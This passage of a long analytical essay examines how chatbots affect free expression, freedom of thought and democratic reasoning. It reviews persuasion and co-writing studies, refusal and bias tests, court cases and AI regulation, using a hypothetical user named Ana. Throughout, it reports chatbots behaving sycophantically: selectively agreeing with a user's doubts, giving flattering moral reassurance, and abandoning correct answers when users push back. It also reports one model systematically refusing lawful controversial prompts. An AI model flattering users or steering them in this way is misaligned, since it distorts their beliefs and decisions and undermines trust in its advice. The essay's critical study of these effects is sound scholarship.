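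Researchers have measured chilling effects elsewhere. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) cites a study which found that visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly after the public learned about US online surveillance in June 2013. The authorities had not become less tolerant or begun to punish people more severely. In Hong Kong, after a new national security law, Twitter users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects.

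No comparable measurement exists for chatbots. Researchers could check whether people raised fewer sensitive subjects after news of the 2025 preservation order, but only the companies hold the data they would need. The Wikipedia result makes a chilling effect plausible, but chatbot users may behave differently because a conversation feels private and the replies are useful. Ana probably worries more about her mother picking up her tablet than about a court.

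### Writing with a chatbot

Writing with a chatbot can influence both the words and the opinions people express. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-3, set up to favour one side, that suggested text as they typed.

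A further 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. Participants whose assistant was slanted towards one side were more likely to argue for that side than those who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. The Council of Europe calls this latent persuasion, because people may adopt and express views without realising the tool has influenced them.

The experiment used an old model and a single writing session, so it is weak evidence of how long the change in attitude lasts. In the later experiment by Velez and colleagues, a hidden slant in conversations about social media also changed attitudes, but the effect had almost disappeared after nine weeks. Even if a writer's opinion returns to what it was, though, readers can still find the assistant's argument in a post published under the writer's name.

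Writing help can also make different people's work more alike, which is easy to miss because each text may get better. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, and the weaker writers gained most. But their stories were also roughly 10% more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas.

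The Council of Europe cites a larger effect in tasks such as thinking up new products, where people's individual ideas improved with AI but the diversity of ideas across the group fell by 41%. The two figures measure different things in different tasks, so they do not show how much AI makes writing uniform in general.

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback significantly reduced the diversity of the essays. The reduction came mainly from the text the model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

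These models had no information about the writer. A chatbot with months of Ana's messages could imitate her style, which might keep her letters from sounding like everyone else's. But it would imitate how she used to write, perhaps when she was angry. The Council of Europe warns that personalisation may narrow people's perspectives. An experiment could test this by having people write letters with chatbots that have memory and chatbots that don't, then measuring how similar each letter is to other people's letters and to the writer's earlier ones.

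How much the loss of variety matters also depends on what people would have written without help. If Ana would have sent the choir a livelier apology of her own, she loses something by using the chatbot's draft. But even a bland letter lets someone express more if they find writing so difficult that they would otherwise have sent nothing.

### Refusals and slanted defaults

A chatbot can limit expression more directly by refusing to discuss a topic. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), in a report for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, tested each of eight models with 64 lawful but controversial prompts on themes such as political discourse, human rights, misinformation and elections.

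Outright refusals had become rare. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more open than in a similar test in early 2024. Grok 4 got a perfect score, which reflects its willingness to answer, not the accuracy of its answers. Alibaba's Qwen3, the clear exception, systematically refused. The researchers link this to Chinese rules that require AI systems to conform to "socialist core values".

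The report also found modest evidence of what it calls soft moderation, in which a model gives arguments against the position it was asked to support. Counterarguments can help a user who is still thinking an issue through, but they get in the way of one who has already decided what to say. Soft moderation can also be harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

Most models were more willing to write abstract arguments than social media posts on the same subjects. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues suggest that developers are more cautious about text that could reach a wide audience. This caution may prevent some harm, but it restricts users more when they want to speak to other people, which is when free speech matters most, according to Brown. The companies' rules on hate speech and disinformation were also vague, so users could not easily predict what a model would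 refuse.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models for political slant. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, with each pair making the same kind of request from opposing political positions, and checked whether both replies were equally thorough and willing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model graded the replies, which may have favoured Claude's own style, although Gemini still scored highest of the four.

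These tests ran prepared prompts about public controversies on models that are now more than a year old. They can't show what happens when someone raises a painful private matter. One participant in the study by Volpato and colleagues described a traumatic childhood experience to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's content policy flagged the message. That may discourage a person who has just said something for the first time from saying it again. The Council of Europe adds that automated filters can misjudge context, especially in art, parody and satire. A filter could make this mistake if Ana asked for a rude sketch about the pastor's sermon.

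### Speakers, listeners and thinkers

Whether the law should protect a chatbot's output depends on why free speech deserves protection. A law requiring chatbots to challenge their users more often might help some users, but it would also give officials a say in what people read.

Speaker-based arguments for free speech are based on people's interest in expressing themselves, so they probably don't apply to an AI model. Brown argues that a right to speak would be pointless for a system that has no interests and cannot reflect on whether it endorses its own words. This argument is not conclusive, because some philosophers think it is deeply uncertain whether AI systems could be conscious. The OSCE declaration, however, affirms that AI cannot claim human rights.

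The developer has a better claim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies make expressive choices when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to display. A company that trains a chatbot to have a certain personality or avoid certain subjects arguably does something similar. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice argued that how strongly a chatbot disagrees with its users is one of these choices. On that view, the rule about challenging users would interfere with the company's speech.

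Brown raises a difficulty for this argument. Under an established US test, conduct counts as expression only if someone intends to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Users may not read any message into a filter that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. Agreeableness may fail the test too, especially if it is a by-product of training and nobody at the company meant it to express anything.

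The user may also be the speaker, for instance when Ana sends her pastor a letter that the chatbot drafted. Brown describes the philosopher Sarah Fisher's argument that users don't control the details of such text enough to count as its sole authors. A user who rewrites the draft, or dictated what it should say, has a stronger claim to authorship than one who sends it unread.

Listener-based arguments for free speech rest on people's interest in hearing ideas, whoever or whatever produced them. Christian Dobson Santiago's *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026) cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Americans who wanted to read the propaganda had a constitutional right to receive it, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no such rights themselves.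 Likewise, Ana could have a right to read a chatbot's criticism of her church even if the chatbot has no right to make it.

A broad right to receive a chatbot's words could block almost any safety rule, because nearly everything a chatbot does reaches the user as words. Dobson Santiago proposes protecting the ideas and information in the output but not the design of the product. A rule requiring age checks would then count as regulating design. The proposal works less well for a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, because the defect is what the chatbot says.

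A right to information can also support regulation. Brown discusses the philosopher Rubén Marciel's view that citizens have an interest in being well informed, which might require governments either to leave information providers alone or to make sure that people hear different views. In the second case, a rule that chatbots must present opposing arguments could serve listeners' rights, but it would still give the government power to decide which arguments count as opposing ones.

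Thinker-based arguments, associated with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, start from people's interest in developing their own minds. In Brown's summary, Shiffrin holds that people need speech to become themselves, because it lets them develop a distinctive perspective. This applies to Ana even when nobody else is listening, since she works out what she thinks partly by typing it. The argument also gives her a reason to object if others can read her conversations, because she might then avoid thoughts she has not yet tested.

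On this approach, AI output deserves protection to the extent that it helps users think. A chatbot that explains forbidden ideas does this, but one that quietly confirms whatever Ana feels may hinder her thinking. The approach fits her case better than the other two arguments do, but courts would struggle to apply it because they would have to judge which conversations help a person think. Giving officials the power to ban unhelpful conversations would also threaten the freedom the argument is meant to protect.

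### What US courts have decided

American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot output. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot. She argued that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

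In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it (WUFT, 2025). She let claims about defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court the same month, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely described him as an embezzler. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because he could not show that the company had been negligent or had acted with "actual malice", a First Amendment standard. Dobson Santiago concludes that the court in effect treated the output like a publisher's speech, but the court never decided whether the output was speech.

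Court rulings about social media give conflicting guidance. Brown cites a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August 2026 ruling by a federal court in San Jose that protected platforms' decisions to block content but not their decisions to recommend it. If courts applied this distinction to chatbots, a company might have more protection for its chatbot's refusals than for the chatbot's advice.

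The question also arises in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the plaintiff says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband, and argues that free speech protections do not shield OpenAI from her claims. For now, companies cannot count on the First Amendment to defeat claims about how they designed a chatbot. A law that banned chatbots from expressing a particular political opinion would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would restrict ideas that users want to read.

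### European and international guidance

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. When the Council of Europe's media committee adopted its guidance note in December 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on generative AI. The note leaves open whether expression produced with AI deserves the same protection as other human expression. It proposes four things to consider:

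- whether a person directed the expression or the system produced it automatically;
- how the developers designed the system, and why;
- what the expression conveys;
- how far the output reflects, changes or departs from what the user meant.

These criteria suit co-writing better than a single ruling on whether AI output is speech. They would treat a letter that Ana dictated and corrected differently from one that an AI agent wrote and sent for her. But their outcomes are less predictable, since two people could send the same words and get different levels of protection.

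The guidance note and the rapporteurs' joint declaration (OSCE) both treat the design of AI systems as a matter of free expression. The note warns that memory can be used to influence later replies, that filters can amount to censorship, and that widespread use can make expression more uniform. The declaration also warns about over-removal and uniformity, and calls for consent and limits on how companies use personal data. It says governments may restrict expression only by law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than necessary. The right to form opinions is absolute and allows no such restrictions, and the declaration treats AI that undermines a person's autonomy as an intrusion on that right.

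Neither text is binding, and some of the remedies conflict. The Council of Europe wants users to be able to download their conversations and move them to a competing product, so that they are not tied to one company. That would make it easier for Ana to leave a chatbot whose filters or slant she disliked, but unless the first company deleted its copy, two companies would then have a record of her doubts.

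## Do the rights to freedom of thought and conscience cover this influence?

Human rights law allows governments, under certain conditions, to limit what people say, but never what they think or believe. This freedom protects Ana whether she stays in her church, leaves it or remains undecided. It is much less clear whether the right also protects her from a chatbot that keeps returning to her doubts. Courts have rarely applied the right, and lawyers disagree about when ordinary influence becomes a violation.

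### An absolute freedom and a limited one

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, binds more than 170 states. Article 18 gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. States may limit how people manifest a belief, for example in worship or teaching, but only by law and only where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. Article 19(1) adds a right to hold opinions without interference.

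Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief the forum internum, and its outward expression the forum externum. ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the OSCE's human rights office, explains that the forum internum has absolute protection. States cannot restrict it in the public interest, and they cannot suspend Article 18 even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

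The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, interprets both articles broadly. Its *General comment No. 22* (1993) extends freedom of thought to all matters and gives thought and conscience the same protection as religion. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011) adds that people may change an opinion whenever and for whatever reason they freely choose. This protects Ana's right to change her mind, but the right helps her against the chatbot only if the chatbot's influence made the change less free.

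Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights has similar wording and expressly includes the freedom to change one's religion or belief. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes this freedom as valuable to atheists, agnostics and sceptics as well as believers, but notes that Article 9 does not cover every opinion or conviction. Ana's considered rejection of her church's teaching would very probably be covered, but the half-formed doubt she mentioned in the first week is less certain to be.

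### Disclosure, punishment and the conditions for free thought

International law does not define "thought". *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first comprehensive attempt within the UN system to set out what the right contains. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, drew on case law, scholarship and consultations to propose four elements of the right. They do not bind states, and he presented them as a contribution to a continuing debate.

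Under the proposal, nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts. Ana typed hers voluntarily, so the chatbot did not violate this part of the right. The state might violate it if police obtained her conversations to find out what she believed, depending on whether a chat log is a thought or the expression of one. Some scholars argue that diaries and search histories can be part of a person's thinking, and some people with dementia use their phones as a substitute for memory.

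If this argument covered Ana's chat log, the police could never read it, even with a warrant in a murder investigation. Shaheed notes that absolute protection for such material would complicate the justice system's work, and that the right to privacy already gives it lesser protection. The right to privacy seems better suited to most of what Ana typed. Stronger protection is easier to justify when a system infers something she never wrote, such as that she no longer believes in God, because she did not choose to reveal it.

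States also may not punish people for their thoughts, whether or not the state has identified those thoughts correctly. Nobody has punished Ana, but many people with similar doubts are in more danger. Shaheed reports that in 2020, leaving a religion was a crime in 21 countries and punishable by death in 12 of them. In such a country, a stored note that a user doubts her religion's teaching could be used as evidence against her, even if the software had mistaken a bad mood for doubt.

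Some of the people Shaheed consulted believe states must also create an environment in which people can think freely. This could include education in critical thinking, access to information and a diverse media. For Ana, it might mean being able to find good arguments for and against her church outside the chatbot. Others warned that governments could use such a duty to justify propaganda or control over information. The risk is greater if a government tries to define the ideal conditions for thought than if it funds libraries and protects independent media.

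### When changing someone's mind becomes impermissible

The remaining element, protection from impermissible alteration of thought, bears most directly on Ana's case. Shaheed distinguishes three ways of altering thought. Coercion usually involves force or threats, and the Covenant's drafters said it did not include "moral or intellectual persuasion". Modification changes the brain directly, for example through drugs or electrical stimulation. Manipulation works through a person's psychology and is the only one of the three that might describe what happened to Ana.

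The law, like philosophy, has no settled definition of manipulation. Shaheed suggests weighing several factors case by case, including these four:

| Factor | What to ask | Ana's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Did she agree freely, knowing what she was agreeing to? | She chose to use the chatbot, but did not know that it would favour her doubts |
| Concealment | Would a reasonable person be aware of the intended influence? | The pattern was hard to see without comparing months of transcripts, but nobody intended it |
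| Unequal power | Did the influencer use its power to promote one account and exclude others? | The company controlled the system, but Ana could have asked for the other side |
| Harm | Did the influence aim at harm or cause it? | It may have damaged her relationships, but people disagree about whether losing a faith is a harm |

These factors give Ana an arguable case but not a strong one. Her case would be much stronger if the company had secretly instructed the chatbot to draw people away from religion, because the influence would then be intended as well as hidden.

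The experts Shaheed consulted also disagree about harm. Some think harm is what separates manipulation from permissible influence. Others say that influence that undermines rational decision-making can violate the right even if it leads to a good result, and that harm only makes the violation worse. On the second view, Ana would not have to prove that leaving the church was bad for her. Shaheed adds that each factor may matter more in some relationships than in others. For instance, a court might find that a parent violated a child's right only if there was harm, because parents influence their children all the time.

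### Protecting beliefs while they form

Rinaldi (2026), in *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, argues that Article 9 does not in practice protect beliefs that are still forming. The right is absolute in principle, but courts have confined it to settled religious and philosophical beliefs. Chatbots influence people while they are making up their minds, through long, personalised conversations that appear neutral. A right that protects only settled beliefs would miss most of what happened to Ana, who began with a doubt and ended with a conviction.

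Rinaldi proposes that courts change how they read two articles of the Convention. They would read Article 9 as protecting the integrity of the process by which people form beliefs and political judgements, and Article 10, which includes freedom of opinion, as protecting the stage between private deliberation and public expression. Ana was at that stage when she tried out arguments for leaving before she was ready to put them to her mother.

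The proposal has the advantage of applying to governments as well as companies. A law requiring chatbots to steer users towards officially approved opinions would also interfere with how people form beliefs. But Rinaldi's argument concerns political manipulation, and covert persuasion had little effect in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The argument may be more useful for personal and religious questions, which users repeatedly raise unprompted.

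ODIHR similarly describes thought as an activity that should proceed unhindered, not just a private space the state must stay out of. It is especially concerned about companion chatbots used by young people and people with mental health problems, and calls for urgent regulation, including bans on some uses.

The brief also revives the idea of a "right to become", which Charles Malik, one of the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw as the essence of freedom. ODIHR worries that people find it harder to change when others can hold their old online posts against them. A chatbot's memory could have a similar effect in private. Ana was free to change her mind, but a note about her doubts from her first week still influenced the advice she received in her eighth, although an evening service had moved her to tears in between.

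### A threshold for manipulation

If the right covers manipulation, courts need a way to separate serious cases from trivial ones. *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom of Thought* (2025), a chapter by Nina Keese and Mark Leiser in a handbook edited by Patrick O'Callaghan and Bethany Shiner, proposes a threshold. Manipulation interferes with freedom of thought when it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". To decide whether it does, Keese and Leiser would ask:

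1. Was the attempted influence, or the person or organisation behind it, hidden?
2. Was the target vulnerable, or did the other side have much more information or power?
3. Did the influence target a serious, coherent and important thought, or mental processes closely linked to a person's ability to run their own life?
4. How often did the influence occur, and for how long?

Ana's case is strong on most of these questions. The company knew far more about the system than she did, the subject was her religion, and the influence continued for three months. Its weak point is the word "attempted", because nobody tried to change her beliefs. A court could read the word broadly enough to cover a company training a chatbot to win users' approval. But winning approval is a different aim from weakening someone's faith, and most businesses want their customers' approval.

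By contrast, the threshold would probably exclude the influence of the chatbot in the basic income experiment. That influence was deliberate and hidden, but the subject rarely came up and mattered little to most people. Excluding it seems right, since it hardly affected most participants' thinking. The threshold would probably also exclude the advice that left out the church's hardship fund if it had happened only once.

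Some scholars cited by ODIHR would also ask how much control people keep over their thoughts afterwards. Ana could still read, pray or talk to a friend who stayed in the choir, but someone in a delusional spiral may be unable to use such opportunities. The case of Eugene Torres, who cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice, would therefore be a better first case for a court than Ana's.

### Why an absolute right may be the wrong tool

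Absolute protection makes the right powerful but hard to apply to everyday influence. If a court found that selective agreement had violated Ana's freedom of thought, it could not weigh the violation against the comfort and practical help she received. The same reasoning might apply to sermons, adverts and friends who tell only one side of a story. Political activists could also try to silence opponents by claiming that their speech manipulates people. Shaheed accepts that people have no right to be free from ordinary persuasion, so the scope of the right depends on where ordinary persuasion ends.

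The European Court of Human Rights has drawn a similar line between sharing a religion and exerting improper pressure. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it ruled in favour of a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of proselytism after he discussed his faith with a woman at her home. But it accepted that persuasion could become improper, for example if it put pressure on people in distress. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it upheld penalties against air force officers for trying to convert men under their command, but not for approaching civilians.

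These rulings concern when a state may punish the persuader, so they do not establish that the listener's absolute right was violated. They suggest that distress and unequal power matter more than whether the speaker wants to change someone's religion. Ana's distress when she first wrote about the pastor helps her case. But an officer can make life difficult for an airman who refuses to listen, while Ana could close the app without fearing punishment.

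The boundary of the absolute right may also be less clear than lawyers usually assume. In a doctoral thesis on Article 9, Roberts (2019) challenged the view that the Convention clearly separates an absolute forum internum from a limited forum externum. If the two overlap, classifying a chatbot's influence as "internal" would not automatically rule out a balancing of interests.

The case law gives little help. One scholar told Shaheed that freedom of thought was "the only human right without any real application". According to Shaheed, the UN Human Rights Committee had by 2021 decided claims about freedom of thought under other rights, with one possible exception. The European Court had avoided the issue too. In *Riera Blume v. Spain* (1999), police had removed people from a religious group and handed them to their families for "deprogramming". The Court found that their detention was unlawful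 and saw no need to examine Article 9.

*A High Degree of Forum Internum Protection under ECHR Article 9* (Roberts, 2023) examines the kinds of case in which Article 9 gives the forum internum strong protection. It discusses deprogramming and coercive psychiatric treatment, both of which are very different from a voluntary conversation with a chatbot. *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (Yildirim-Vranckaert, 2024) finds that human rights treaties protect people from manipulation in theory but have done little in practice. It also concludes that the treaties' drafting history does not settle how the right applies to modern techniques.

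Another obstacle is that these treaties bind states, while private companies run the chatbots, so Ana could not take the company to the European Court. She would have to seek a remedy in her own country and then argue that her government had failed to protect her. According to the Court's guide, Article 9 can require states to act, for instance to protect people from attacks by others because of their religion. Extending this duty to cover a chatbot's selective agreement would be a large step.

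Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under UN principles on business, but Ana cannot enforce it in court. Shaheed recommends that technology companies examine whether their products could violate freedom of thought, choose safer designs, publish regular reports and allow independent research. These steps would help even if no court recognised a violation, because outsiders have little access to the conversations they would need to study.

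### Conscience and advice that bends

Conscience is a person's capacity to judge right and wrong for themselves. ODIHR compares it to an inner tribunal and argues that it works only if the person's thinking is their own. The law protects conscience as strictly as thought, but treats it as something only human beings have. The European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide that an organisation can have freedom of thought and religion but cannot exercise freedom of conscience, so a company could not defend a chatbot's moral advice as an exercise of its own conscience under Article 9.

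People ask chatbots for moral and religious guidance, but there is no good estimate of how many. The Reddit posts described earlier are examples, and Huang and colleagues cite work in which people asked AI systems theological questions and used them to interpret scripture, particularly when religious authorities were distant, contested or unavailable. Ana fits this description because she had quarrelled with the pastor who was her religious authority. Most research is conceptual or concerns specific systems, so it provides little evidence about ordinary use of general chatbots.

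*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) suggests that such advice can change moral judgements. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each participant first read a ChatGPT answer that argued either for or against the sacrifice. Participants tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. The dilemma was artificial and the model is now old, so the study is weak evidence about decisions that people have thought about for months.

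The usage studies described earlier give more reason for concern. People who asked chatbots about right and wrong mostly wanted verdicts, and Anthropic found Claude far more sycophantic when giving guidance on spirituality than when giving personal guidance in general. Religion may therefore be a subject on which people want an authoritative answer and are unusually likely to get one that agrees with them.

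A chatbot can support conscience by adapting its advice to the person who asks. A Catholic and a Quaker may have different duties by their own standards, so a chatbot that gave both the same answer could be imposing someone else's morality. Ana might also prefer an adviser that starts from her values over a pastor who starts from the church's rules.

Advice becomes a problem when it follows Ana's wishes instead of her values. A conscience is useful partly because it sometimes helps people recognise that they have done wrong by standards they accept. Suppose Ana cares about fairness and asks whether she treated the pastor fairly. An adviser who respected her conscience would apply her own idea of fairness to everything she did, including anything she had left out. An adviser who simply reassured her would not apply that standard, although she might come away feeling that she had examined her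 conscience. Over three months, such reassurance could weaken her conscience without changing any of her stated values.

Ana can test for this by opening a temporary chat, describing the same quarrel and values, and saying that she hopes to stay in the church. If the new answer is more favourable to the pastor, what she wanted to hear probably influenced the first one.

A chatbot that never adapted would not be neutral either. Huang and colleagues cite scholars who argue that AI systems may contain particular theological assumptions while lacking accountability, lived experience and a grounding in doctrine. The chatbot would serve Ana's conscience better if it explained which moral or religious assumptions its answer depended on and let her decide.

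### Bans on manipulation and rules for companion chatbots

Ordinary legislation can bind companies directly and set limits without deciding what counts as thought. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), the ban applies if:

- an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
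- a person consequently makes a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Ana would struggle to meet these conditions. The Act covers effects as well as aims, so the company need not have intended to distort her decision. But the word "purposefully" could exclude agreement that arose as a by-product of training. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have stayed in the church. A regulator could not call her loss of faith a significant harm without taking sides on religion. A breakdown in her relationship with her mother would be easier to treat as harm, though harder to attribute to the chatbot.

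The ban is better suited to severe cases. In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target*, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues that it covers addictive chatbots linked to serious mental illness or death. Mantelero cites the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which regulators should consider how vulnerable children and people with mental health problems are. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans the harmful exploitation of certain vulnerabilities, including those due to age or disability. Where both bans could apply, the choice between them under the guidelines depends on which aspect of the exploitation is dominant.

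Companies may reply that users knew what the service was and chose to use it anyway. Mantelero compares this reply to an argument made about tobacco and says the reply fails when a product's addictive design has weakened the user's ability to choose. The reply is stronger in Ana's case, since nothing suggests she was addicted.

Mantelero also argues that the law should prohibit AI systems that interfere with freedom of thought, instead of weighing their risks, because that freedom is absolute. But this argument applies to a system only once someone has shown that it interferes with freedom of thought, which is the point in dispute. For less severe effects on mental health or mental integrity, Mantelero would rely on assessing the risk to fundamental rights and then reducing it. This approach seems more practical for a chatbot that gives mostly useful advice with a slight slant.

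New York and California were among the first US states to regulate companion chatbots. China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The table describes that draft, and the final rules may differ.

| Law | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services; remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human |
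| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Tell users that they are talking to AI if they could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal thoughts; remind children to take breaks; injured users can sue |
| China's draft rules | Published for comment in December 2025 | Do not design services to replace social contact or create dependence; do not use emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions; remind users to pause after two hours |

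New York's law comes closest to describing Ana's chatbot, because its definition of an AI companion includes remembering earlier conversations and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. But the definition also requires the system to ask unprompted questions about emotions, which a general assistant may not do. Even if the law applied, Ana would only get a reminder that the chatbot is not human, which she already knows. The American laws mainly address suicide, deception about whether users are talking to a machine, and risks to children, and neither law limits how often a chatbot may agree with an adult.

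China's draft regulates the relationship between user and chatbot more directly. Its rule against designing for dependence might help someone who had stopped seeing friends, and its rule on emotional traps resembles the EU's ban on manipulation. But the draft also prohibits content that promotes illegal religious activities, and in China the state decides which religious activities are legal. Suppose a user there, unlike Ana, was thinking of joining an unregistered church. The same draft that protects her from manipulation could also keep the chatbot from discussing her choice openly.

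Legislators could avoid this problem by regulating how companies test their chatbots instead of what the chatbots may say about religion. For example, a law could require companies to test whether a chatbot's advice changes when a user's wishes change but the facts and the user's values stay the same, and to publish the results. Officials would not have to decide what is a fair account of Ana's church, and Ana could see how much the chatbot tends to tell people what they want to hear.

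## What do theories of democracy require of citizens' private reasoning?

Human rights law protects Ana's thinking for her own sake. Other citizens also have an interest in it, because she votes on laws that bind them. Suppose her country calls a referendum on assisted dying, which she has always opposed, as her church does. Her faith is weakening, and she now discusses the question with the chatbot in the evenings. Theorists of democracy disagree about how much it matters how she decides. Some think she should first face serious objections to her view, while others care mainly that she can help vote a government out.

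### Mill: opponents who mean it

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who cannot answer the case against an opinion have no good grounds for holding it, even if it is true. He wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought it was not enough for people to hear opposing arguments from their own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach refutations. He wanted people to hear the arguments from those who believe them and defend them as well as they can.

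Mill's text partly supports the idea that a chatbot could play this part on request. He said that where an important truth has no opponents, people must imagine them and supply the best arguments a devil's advocate could make. He also regretted the loss of Socratic dialogue and medieval disputation, and hoped teachers would find a substitute that made learners face the difficulties of a question as forcefully as a real opponent would. A chatbot told to argue for assisted dying could do this at any time, and probably better than most of Ana's acquaintances.

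But Mill meant these substitutes for questions that people no longer dispute. Assisted dying has many committed supporters and opponents, and he thought it absurd to forgo real opposition when it was available. He also argued that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory if objectors have no chance to show that it isn't. A hospice nurse would tell Ana that she had missed the point. A chatbot is more likely to accept a weak answer, since Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. Ana also has to ask the chatbot for opposition, and she is least likely to do so when she feels sure. It could serve as Mill's substitute if she told it to press her hard, but it would not replace the people who disagree with her.

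It could still be better than what most people have. Mill thought that 99 in 100 educated people had never put themselves in their opponents' position. Even the agreeable chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment probably raised points that people had not considered.

Mill also wanted people to practise judging. In the chapter of *On Liberty* on individuality, he argued that people exercise judgement only when they make a choice, and that it improves only with use, as muscles do. Someone who follows custom, he thought, makes no choice. His argument counts equally against asking a chatbot how to vote and voting as the pastor does. If Ana compared reasons during her evenings with the chatbot, and didn't just swap one authority for another, she may have chosen a view on assisted dying for the first time.

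Researchers could test this by asking people like Ana to make the case for each side a month later, without the chatbot. Committed campaigners from each side would then judge whether their position had been described fairly. The persuasion trials measured how much people changed their views, which is little evidence of whether they understood the views they rejected.

### Habermas: understanding and effect

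In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which a speaker tries to produce an effect, such as a sale or a vote. People who seek understanding implicitly claim that what they say is true, that it is right by shared norms and that they mean it. They must be ready to give reasons if someone challenges any of these claims. Habermas ties the legitimacy of laws to this kind of discussion, so a country could hold fair elections and still fall short of his standard if most of its political talk were strategic.

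A chatbot trained for approval looks strategic, because training selects replies for their effect on raters. But a salesman wants something from the customer in front of him, whereas *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that reward models track the combined preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the current user. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes the term "functional strategic action" for fitting a message to its expected reception without the intentions that Habermas's theory assumes. Habermas also described strategic talk that even the speaker doesn't recognise as strategic, which he called systematically distorted communication. This is closer to Ana's conversations than deliberate manipulation is, though it too assumes a speaker with a mind.

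*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes taking up what someone says from taking full part in a practice where speakers challenge and correct one another, though the two usually go together in human conversation. Ana can take up the chatbot's account of Dutch law on assisted dying, check it and reason from it. But the chatbot cannot answer for that account as a neighbour would, and it might defend the opposite tomorrow if she asked in a different mood. The chatbot can therefore supply reasons that people use in communicative action without being a full participant in it.

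People who think sincerity requires a mind will not accept a chatbot as a sincere partner in the search for understanding, however well it is trained. If what mainly matters is responsiveness to reasons, the question is open and researchers could test it. They could give a chatbot a good objection in one conversation and mere annoyance in another, and compare how often each makes it change its answer. A partner in the search for understanding would yield to the objection but not to the annoyance. In a test by UNESCO and University College London, models abandoned correct answers about climate mostly at the first objection, which is not encouraging.

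### Dahl: a tutor for every citizen

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl included "enlightened understanding" among the criteria of a democratic process. By this he meant that citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities to learn, before a decision is due, which choice would best serve their interests. Dahl required only the opportunity, so a country can meet this criterion even if some citizens don't use it. A patient AI tutor seems well suited to providing such an opportunity. Ana can ask it what the proposed law would allow, have the answer explained again, and ask questions she would be embarrassed to ask a doctor.

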